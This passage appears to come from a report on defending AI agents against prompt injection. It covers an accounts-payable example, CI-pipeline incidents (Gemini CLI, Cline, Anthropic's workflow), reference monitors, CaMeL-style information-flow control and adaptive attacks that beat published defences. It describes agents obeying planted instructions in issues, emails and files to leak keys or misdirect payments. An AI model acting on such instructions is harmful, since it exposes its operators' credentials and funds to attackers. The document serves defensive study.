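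Pinning would have stopped the fact tool but not Invariant Labs' second experiment, which needed no malicious server. The researchers sent the user a WhatsApp message containing similar instructions, and the agent leaked the user's contacts.

A matching hash shows only that a description hasn't changed since approval. If invisible characters hid an instruction from the person who approved the description, the hash covers that instruction too.

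The code behind a description can also change while the hash stays the same. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) reports that two releases of the reference Git server, 2025.11.25 and 2025.12.18, present the same relevant description. The later release contains the fix for injected options, so a client that compared only descriptions couldn't tell the vulnerable version from the repaired one. The company can pin the code too, but only if it runs its own copy of the server.

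*When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* also found that the same call could have opposite effects in neighbouring versions of a server. If an agent asks GitHub's server to create a code repository and gives only a name, the repository is private in version 1.4 but public in version 1.3. An agent might read version 1.4's description and leave out the privacy setting, but the repository would be public if an operator returned the server to version 1.3 before the call arrived. Explicitly requesting a private repository worked in both versions. Companies that write their own tool definitions can require agents to state important parameters explicitly.

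Frequent updates make pinning tiresome. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) compared servers' original tools with their latest versions and found that developers had modified 32.5% and deprecated another 22.1%. If each harmless rewording triggers a request for approval, people may stop reading the requests.

One response is to ask the user only when an update gives the agent more power. Suppose the bank adds an optional `repeat` parameter to `pay`, which turns a single payment into a monthly one. Every old call still works, so the company's existing tests pass, but the payment agent can now commit the company to future payments. *SchemaCaps* (2026) looks for such updates. Its pilot covered 565 pairs of successive releases from 39 packages, and its core cases came from only six servers. That suggests a filter could spare users many requests. However, the researchers settled their final classifier after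 seeing pilot data, so it needs a test on fresh releases.

*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) tracked a registry for 89 days and found that rechecking only the servers that have changed most often misses too many of the descriptions that need another look, though it might save companies effort. The paper recommends tying each approval to the exact content and also checking every server regularly.

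### Models that suppliers update

The three agents probably use a model that runs on its supplier's computers. If the supplier offers dated versions, the company can name one in its settings to avoid an automatic switch to a newer model. The company never receives the model itself, so it can't confirm the version with a hash and has to trust the supplier. A company that runs a freely available model on its own machines can confirm the version by hashing the model file.

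Pinning a model version helps keep earlier test results relevant, but suppliers eventually withdraw old versions. The company can retest the agents before each switch and run a smaller set of tests every day to catch unannounced changes. These measures don't make the model harder to mislead.

### Agents inside the build pipeline

The build process can itself be a target when it includes an agent. On the code-sharing site GitHub, anyone can usually report a fault in a public project by opening an issue, or propose a change through a pull request. These submissions often trigger automated workflows. Microsoft (2026) explains that such workflows used to follow predefined steps, whereas one with an agent interprets what people write and decides what to do next. The machine running the workflow may also hold credentials for publishing software.

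Aikido Security, a company that sells code scanners, disclosed this weakness in December 2025. Daelman's *PromptPwnd* describes a test on a private copy of the repository for Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. The test used an issue that contained both a complaint about a broken login button and an instruction for the agent that sorted new issues. The agent replaced the issue's text with the project's access keys, so anyone who could read the issue could copy them. Google fixed the workflow within four days. Aikido found the same pattern at at least five Fortune 500 companies and released free scanning rules that detect it.

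Cline, an open-source coding agent, had added a similar workflow on 21 December. The workflow's agent read new issues and could run shell commands. According to *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), the agent had no permission to change Cline's code, but it shared a cache of saved files with the workflow that published nightly releases. Someone who misled the agent through an issue's title could fill the cache until GitHub deleted the genuine files, then substitute altered ones. The nightly workflow would run the altered files while it held Cline's publishing credentials.

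In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan says he reported the flaw on 1 January and that Cline dealt with it only after he published it on 9 February. Cline then removed the workflow within 30 minutes but deleted the wrong credential for npm, a registry of software packages. On 17 February, someone used the credential that remained to publish a new version of Cline's command-line tool, which stayed up for about eight hours. Its only functional change was to install OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source program. Khan considers the issue-reading agent the most obvious way in, but he couldn't confirm that the intruder used it.

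Khan notes that Aikido had already described the exact mistake in Cline's workflow, so a scan with Aikido's rules would probably have found it. Cline now publishes each version with a signed statement that links it to a source commit and a workflow run. The February version would have lacked that statement. But the statement would have been valid if an attacker had altered files inside the genuine nightly workflow, so it also mattered that Cline stopped using the cache in workflows that handle publishing credentials. Pinning the model didn't help, because the workflow named a dated version of Claude Opus 4.5 that followed the planted instruction in all of Khan's tests.

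Researchers found more of these flaws during 2026. *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) describes one in Anthropic's GitHub workflow and reports that attackers had already exploited variants of the misconfiguration. The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action* explains that a single GitHub issue, worded like an error message, could have given an attacker write access to a workflow that thousands of projects use. In April, Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* covered attacks on agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. These attacks sent stolen keys out through GitHub comments and commits.

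Some projects have withstood such attacks. In February and March 2026, an AI agent called hackerbot-claw targeted several projects, including two belonging to the monitoring company Datadog, which receives nearly 10,000 pull requests a week. Datadog says its existing controls worked and that it strengthened them afterwards.

Developers can test their pipelines under realistic conditions with the framework from *GitInject* (2026), which creates temporary GitHub repositories and triggers real workflow runs instead of simulating the agent's tool calls. A pipeline that passes such tests may still be vulnerable to a new variation of an attack, as Elad Meged of Novee Security found when he attacked the pipelines of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. More than 100 public repositories have similar configurations, according to SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues*.

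Anthropic patched each flaw that Meged reported, but he told Help Net Security (*An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*, 2026) that he learned from each patch where to look next. By the final round, he was recovering secrets through a channel that all the earlier fixes had left open, so the patched system would have passed a test suite built from his previous attacks.

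## Controls that act while agents are running

A company can stop the thief's payment with a short, ordinary program that checks the account number in each `pay` call against a register of confirmed supplier accounts. The check runs after the email arrives and before the money moves, so nobody has to predict what the email will contain. It works even if the email has misled the agents, as long as they can't change or bypass the check.

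In tests, the strictest runtime controls have stopped nearly every attack, but they have also blocked a lot of harmless work. They depend on people to write the rules and keep the records accurate.

### The reference monitor

A reference monitor is a program that every action must pass through and that the agents can't alter. Security engineers also want it to be small enough for people to check thoroughly, which is a good reason not to use a language model as the monitor.

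In the accounts-payable system, the payment agent holds the token for the bank. If the company added a monitor but left the token with the agent, the agent could call the bank directly. The monitor therefore has to hold the token, and the network has to block every other route to the bank. The agents also must not be able to change the rules or the supplier register. Otherwise an email could lead the planner to add the thief's account to the register, and the check would approve the payment.

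*Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes software for running agents that follows this division. The model can only propose an action, and the application that hosts the agent decides whether to carry it out. Built-in tools, plug-ins, MCP servers and sub-agents come under the same permission system, so the host can apply its rules in one place. Jin and colleagues claim that the design makes agents easier to govern and inspect, but they do not claim a formal guarantee of safety.

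### Checking one payment

Suppose the thief's version of invoice 4471 has arrived and the payment agent proposes this call:

`pay("Halden Paper", "...8852", 2340.00, "Invoice 4471")`

The monitor needs each value's provenance, the record of where the value came from. It can't rely on the agent for this, because a misled agent might give the wrong source. Software outside the model has to label each value when a tool returns it and keep the label attached as the value moves through the system.

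The monitor then applies a rule:

```
when an agent proposes pay(payee, account, amount, memo):
    order = unpaid approved order whose number is in memo
    refuse if there is no such order
    refuse if memo is not exactly "Invoice " + order.number
    refuse if payee is not order.payee
    refuse if amount is not order.amount
    refuse if source(account) is not supplier_register
    refuse if account is not supplier_register[payee]
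    otherwise allow
```

| Parameter | Proposed value | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payee | Halden Paper | Approved order | Pass |
| Account | ...8852 | Supplier's email | Fail |
| Amount | €2,340 | Approved order | Pass |
| Memo | Invoice 4471 | Approved order | Pass |

One failure is enough for the monitor to refuse the payment and report the reason. If it had allowed the payment, it would have had to send the bank exactly the call it checked and mark the order as paid in the same step. If these were separate steps, two copies of the payment agent could both find the order unpaid and pay it twice.

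The rule checks both the account number and where it came from. Comparing the number with the register is enough to stop the thief. The source check is stricter and would reject even Halden Paper's genuine account if an agent had copied it from the email. This is useful if a supplier has several registered accounts and the company doesn't want an outsider to choose between them. The planner can pass both checks by looking the account up in the register.

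Unlike the policy program in Safin and colleagues' experiment, this rule reads the values in the call.

### Following values through the system

Most parameters have no list of correct values as convenient as the supplier register. For these, a monitor can use information-flow tracking, which labels data at its source and copies the labels to anything derived from it.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) ranks labels from most to least trusted: values written into the program, values from the user, output from outside tools, and output from a model that has read untrusted text. A value made from several others takes the least trusted of their labels. If the planner adds a delivery charge from an email to the price on an approved order, the total counts as untrusted.

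Labels can also record who may read a value. For example, a competing supplier's prices might be readable only by the company's staff. A payment memo containing those prices would inherit the restriction, and the monitor would block the payment because Halden Paper can read the memo.

Such tracking is difficult in ordinary agents because once an email enters the context window, anything the model writes afterwards might depend on it. To be safe, a tracker would have to label all of that output untrusted, and the agent could soon do little.

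CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere published in 2025, deals with this by keeping the email away from the model that plans. It uses two models, as Willison proposed in 2023. The privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a program for the task. The quarantined model extracts information from untrusted text but has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program, keeps the labels and checks the rules before each tool call.

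For the accounts-payable company, the privileged model might write this:

```
for order in unpaid_orders():
    email   = find_invoice(order.number)
    account = quarantined_model("Find the account number", email)
    pay(order.payee, account, order.amount, "Invoice " + order.number)
```

An instruction hidden in the email can't add a step, because the privileged model finished the program before the system opened the email. It can still change the value the quarantined model returns as `account`, and so can a false invoice with no hidden instruction. Planning in advance therefore protects the choice of tools but not the values passed to them. The labels address this by marking `account` as output from the quarantined model, so a rule can block payment to it.

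Nikolaou and colleagues write a rule for payments in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events:

AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

AG means "at every point on every possible path", and a tainted value is one with an untrusted label. So whenever the program sends money, neither the recipient nor the amount may come from an untrusted source. This rule would reject the program above whether the invoice is genuine or the thief's. Replacing the program's third line with a lookup in the supplier register would fix the problem.

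### Checking a plan before it runs

CaMeL applies its rules as each tool call comes up, so a program may run for some time before it reaches a forbidden step. CaMeLoT adds a check before the program starts. It converts the program into a diagram of possible states, and a model checker searches every path through the diagram for a violation. If the checker finds one, it returns the path, and the privileged model can try to repair the program.

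Nikolaou and colleagues could fully reproduce 22 of 28 CaMeL security policies this way. Others depend on facts that nobody knows in advance, such as who will have access to a file when the agent shares it, so CaMeL's own checks still have to run.

Examining the whole plan also reveals missing steps. In one of the researchers' examples, an agent that investigates security alerts must get approval before it disconnects a computer, and must eventually close or escalate any ticket it opens. A check on a single call can't establish that the agent will later close or escalate the ticket. CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans the researchers prepared, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers designed the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express, so the results show what the extra check adds but are little evidence of how often agents write such plans.

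When a system has several agents, one agent's message can reach the next as a trusted request, as Peters-Gill and colleagues showed. The labels therefore have to travel with the message, and the receiving agent's monitor has to be able to rely on them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends tagging data with its origin at every handoff. It also describes a simpler method in which agents handle only placeholders. The planner would order a payment to `<HALDEN_ACCOUNT>`, and trusted software would fill in the account number after checking that the recipient may have it.

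### Attacks stopped and work lost

Many tests of these defences use AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do banking, travel, messaging and office tasks while some of the data contains planted instructions. *SPA* (2026) reports AgentDojo results for a system that plans first, both with and without label checks.

| Configuration | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Planning first, no label checks | 4 of 949 | 53.0% |
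| Planning first, with label checks | 0 of 949 | 29.0% |

Planning first had already stopped nearly all the attacks, though the model's own resistance may have helped. The label checks prevented four more but reduced the useful work completed by almost half. All four attacks were in the banking tasks, so a company might reasonably apply the strict checks to payments and use looser ones elsewhere.

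Label checks made a much larger difference in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which reran CaMeL with its policies off and on. With the policies off, 138 of 141 attempts in one category of attack succeeded against a system running the model MiMo-v2.5. Turning them on stopped every attack but sharply reduced the number of completed tasks.

Two other attacks in the reruns got past the separation between planning and reading, and there were no policy checks to stop them. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a program with a branch for each tool, so that it could carry out whatever instruction it found in the file. This gave the file's author control of the tools.

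Nikolaou and colleagues found that, using Claude Haiku 4.5, CaMeL completed 49 of 97 harmless AgentDojo tasks and CaMeLoT completed 51. Both failed on 22 tasks because the plan didn't do what the user wanted, though a stronger model would probably reduce these failures. Both also blocked 17 tasks, even though none contained an attack. Six of those 17 were among the 16 banking tasks, perhaps because paying a bill often means taking details from a document.

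Newer controls are designed to preserve more of an agent's work. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes FIDES, a system that hides selected data from the planner, and reports only a "modest loss in utility". *APPA* (2026) helps an agent recover after a refusal instead of abandoning the task. No attack succeeded against it in the reported tests, compared with 30.0 to 39.5% in matched runs with permissive controls.

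Explaining why a call failed can help an agent recover, but it can also help a misled agent look for a way around the rule. If the monitor returns an error saying that the account isn't in the register, the agent should then look up the right account, and it must not be able to add the wrong one to the register.

### What the checks cost

*AgentSys* (2026) compares how many tokens several defences use on AgentDojo, and *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) compares their running times.

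| Defence | Tokens used | Running time compared with no defence |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 6.09 million | Not measured |
| AgentSys | 3.25 million | Not measured |
| Progent | 2.60 million | 1.2 times |
| DRIFT | 2.37 million | 7.3 times |
| Tool-Guard | Not measured | 3.7 times |

The two columns come from separate experiments, so they can't support a precise ranking. They do suggest that token use is a poor guide to delay, since DRIFT used the fewest tokens of the four measured but had the longest running time of the three timed.

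Much of the overhead comes from extra model calls. *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks* (2025) found that rules written by hand add almost no tokens. Task Shield, by contrast, calls a model to examine every tool call and every result. The rule for `pay` needs only a few lookups and comparisons, so its main overhead is the staff time spent maintaining the register.

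### Which control catches which failure

A company can combine a policy on tool calls with other controls, each of which addresses different problems.

| Control | Earlier failures it can stop | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Policy on tool calls | Wrong accounts, dangerous command options, confidential prices in a memo | A value that matches a false record |
| Network allowlist | Requests to an attacker's own site | Data sent through an approved service |
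| Sandbox | Damage from injected code to files and machines outside it | Harmful use of tools that the agent needs, such as `pay` |
| Detection model | Crude planted instructions | Reworded instructions, and false invoices that contain none |
| Human approval | A changed account, if the screen shows the change | Errors that the reviewer can't recognise or has stopped looking for |
| Behaviour monitoring | Unusual file access, or data passed between agents through shared files | A harmful action that finishes before the alarm |

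According to Help Net Security, the guidance by Rittenhouse and Johnson recommends writing tool policies with Cedar and Open Policy Agent, which evaluate requests against written rules. It calls default-deny at each tool call the most critical pattern for securing agents. Under default-deny, the monitor refuses any call that no rule allows, so agents cannot use a new tool until someone writes a rule allowing it.

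Neither language supplies the facts a decision depends on. A Cedar rule can require the account to match the register, but the company has to provide the register and send the account number to the policy engine with the request.

Allowlists and sandboxes limit what an agent can reach but do not check why it acts. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of an injected prompt that makes an agent with permission to send email send out sensitive data in a plausible message. The attack on Claude Cowork used the same weakness to upload files to an approved site under the attacker's account. A policy can reduce this risk by checking the recipient, the account in use and the labels on the data.

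### Watching behaviour and stopping agents

Some controls observe agents and intervene after a violation. *Attestation is All You Need* presents AEGIS, which does this for agents on supercomputers. Each agent starts with a profile of permitted files, network addresses, tools and data volumes. Software on each machine records the agent's requests to the operating system and regularly sends signed evidence to a central verifier. Depending on how serious the violation is, AEGIS can slow the agent down, remove its access, suspend it or shut it down.

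AEGIS also compares the actions of different agents. If one agent writes to a file and another reads it soon afterwards, the verifier can raise an alert about a possible hidden channel. A monitor that watched each agent separately would record two ordinary file operations. A system like AEGIS could have detected the message board in the Hugging Face intrusion only if it had monitored the package service where the agents left their messages.

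When it received evidence every second, AEGIS detected all four kinds of attack in its tests, with a median delay of under a second. The profiles alone detected 75% of attacks, and detecting the rest required a second layer that matches known attack patterns. An attacker can disguise a pattern, so 75% is probably the better estimate of the detection rate for new attacks. Even a short delay would be too long for the thief's invoice, because the bank may already have accepted the payment. Detection is more useful against theft that takes many steps, such as copying a large dataset.

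The same reasoning supports automatic cut-offs. The AWS and SANS guidance recommends suspending an agent as soon as it crosses a threshold, without waiting for a person to confirm. For example, the monitor might suspend the payment agent after three refused payments in an hour. The company would then revoke the agent's credentials, block its outgoing traffic, disable its tools and restrict its access to data.

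Stopping one agent may not stop the work it has delegated to other agents. If the company suspended the planner but left its queued orders in place, the payment agent could keep making payments. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* therefore recommends that shutting down an orchestrator also shut down its sub-agents, and that agents have a time limit in case the shutdown signal fails.

### Attackers who adapt

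A defence that does well against a fixed set of attacks can still fail against an attacker who studies it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) defeated 12 published defences by studying them, most in more than 90% of attempts. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

The researchers proposed attacks, scored the results and used the most promising attacks to write the next round. They automated this loop in several ways and ran a competition with more than 500 human participants.

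| Defence | How it works | Adaptive attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching | Mark text by source or repeat the user's request | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to resist injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Use a separate model to detect attacks | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Uses a separate model to detect attacks | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the task again without the user's request and compares the tool calls | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the design |

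MetaSecAlign let through only 2% of a fixed set of attacks on AgentDojo. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, and the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

These attackers had large computing budgets, and their search against the detectors received each detector's confidence score after every attempt. A thief might lack these advantages. One who emails invoices to a company may learn only whether the money arrives. But a determined attacker can buy the same detection product and practise on it. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks.

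None of the 12 defences was a policy engine or an information-flow system, so the results don't show that those would fail in the same way. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) also cites a study in which attacks broke eight other defences more than half the time. It argues that the defences that survive tend to rely on things an attacker can't easily change, such as where a piece of text came from. For example, rewording an email doesn't add its account number to the supplier register. The attacker would have to get the register changed, perhaps by phoning the accounts department and pretending to be Halden Paper.

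### Rules and records that are wrong

Someone has to identify every route that needs a rule. In the tests of APPA, one competing configuration left the path from the agent's memory to the user unchecked, and 103 of 150 attacks through memory succeeded. In one comparison, that configuration also completed every harmless memory task, while APPA completed 71 of 150, so a company that looked only at completed tasks would have preferred the system with the unchecked path.

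Rules also need maintenance. When Halden Paper changes banks, the monitor will refuse its genuine invoices until someone confirms the new account. If confirmation takes two weeks, staff will be tempted to add an exception for urgent payments, which a thief can exploit by marking an invoice urgent. AEGIS can save time by using a language model to write an agent's profile from a description of its task, but any mistake in the profile becomes part of the control.

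Rules can work as written and still permit a wrong action. *The LLMbda Calculus* found that information-flow systems have trouble with payments in which the user tells the agent to follow a document. For example, if a clerk asks the agent to pay whatever an invoice says, the clerk has also authorized payment of a thief's invoice. One of the two successful attacks in CaMeL's original evaluation was of this kind, and CaMeL's designers had excluded it from their threat model. *The LLMbda Calculus* treats such cases as a limit of the whole approach, because four independent systems ended up with the same few failures.

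The supplier register solves this for account numbers, but it doesn't help if an employee approves an order for goods that never arrive. The payee, account and amount would all match, so the monitor would allow the payment.

### When approval becomes routine

Human approval can catch some of these errors, but only while reviewers pay attention. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes how reviewers come to trust automated output too much, tire of repeated requests and may eventually lose the skill to judge them. Their oversight can weaken in these ways long before a harmful action gets through.

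Suppose a clerk can properly check 30 payments an hour, or 240 in an eight-hour day, and the agents propose 400 a day. The clerk will have to rush or skip some checks if every payment needs approval. If only payments to new or changed accounts need it, and these make up one payment in 50, the clerk has eight to check.

The report recommends setting a limit on each reviewer's workload. When requests exceed the limit, the system should slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. The report also suggests adding known errors to the queue to measure how many of them reviewers catch. Each month, the accounts-payable company could add ten test invoices with altered accounts, as long as the monitor prevents real payments on them. If the clerks approve six of the ten, the company shouldn't count their approval as strong protection.

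The AWS and SANS guidance similarly sends high-impact actions to a person, however confident the system is, and lets low-impact actions run unattended when confidence is high. Small payments may not count as low-impact, because a thief can split a large theft into many of them.

### Agents that belong to different organisations

So far, one company has controlled all three agents. If Halden Paper begins using its own agent to send invoices and answer questions, the accounts-payable company can't inspect that agent, change its instructions or shut it down. The accounts-payable company may not even notice the change, because a message from an agent can look just like one from an employee.

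*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute prepared for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources in August 2026, groups controls by who can operate them. It distinguishes systems under one organisation, systems whose members share an agreement, and open environments with no common authority.

| Task | One organisation | Shared agreement | Open environment |
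|---|---|---|---|
| Check an agent's tool calls | The organisation | Each member, for its own agents | Each organisation, for its own agents |
| Define message formats and terms | The organisation | The members or the platform that connects them | Nobody, unless both sides adopt a voluntary standard |
| Stop a harmful agent | The organisation | Its owner, or the platform if the rules allow | Its owner, while others can only refuse to deal with it |
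| Reverse a completed deal | The organisation, if the deal is internal | The members, under terms they agreed beforehand | Often nobody |

The company can always keep a monitor in front of its own `pay` function. But if Halden Paper's agent labels an account number as verified, the monitor has to treat that label as outside data unless an agreement gives it some way to check the claim.

Words can also mean different things to different organisations. One agent might use "authorised" to mean that a manager has approved a budget, while the other takes it to mean that the supplier can ship the goods. Both messages could fit the same schema. The report recommends agreeing on what such words mean and having both agents restate the terms of a deal before they commit to it.

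In one of the report's examples, a buyer authorises an agent to spend up to $20,000, then lowers the limit to $10,000 during negotiations. The agent checks its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. Checking again just before committing would prevent this. After the deal, the buyer can't simply cancel, because the seller may already have acted on it. A marketplace could provide a cooling-off period, but neither the buyer nor its agent can create one alone.

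The report advises organisations operating in an open environment to assume that any unfamiliar agent may be hostile. They can restrict what their own agents can do, or let them interact only through infrastructure that supports standards they trust, though much of that infrastructure is still immature.

### What companies run today

The Gradient Institute consulted people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent suppliers about the agents they had in operation by mid-2026, and found two main patterns. Internal agents helped with work such as coding and research, where a person or a test could check the result. Customer-facing agents had narrow tasks, written procedures and strict limits on their actions.

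Some companies already let agents handle business deals within limits. Walmart uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate with suppliers within set parameters, although people still negotiate for the suppliers. In January 2026, Mastercard introduced a payment service in Australia that lets a cardholder authorise an agent to make a purchase and lets the merchant and the banks recognise that an agent made it.

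Companies sell products that include network limits, sandboxes, approval requests and detection models. Claude Cowork restricts outgoing traffic, Amazon Bedrock offers a filter for prompt attacks, and Google sells Model Armor, one of the detectors that Nasr and colleagues defeated. Cedar and Open Policy Agent are also available. The AWS and SANS guidance recommends them for checking agents' tool calls but doesn't show how many companies use them that way.

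There is little public evidence that companies use CaMeL or its successors for real work. Nikolaou and colleagues built CaMeLoT by extending Google's published research code, and they sometimes had to make the model rewrite plans that used operations their system didn't support.

Systems like the accounts-payable example are also uncommon. The organisations the Gradient Institute consulted rarely connected agents across business functions, although coding products do create worker agents for parts of a task. In the narrow customer-facing systems, often only one agent was active at a time, and it received the full original context when it took over. Handing over the full context avoids some of the errors summaries introduce, but it also passes along any planted instruction word for word.
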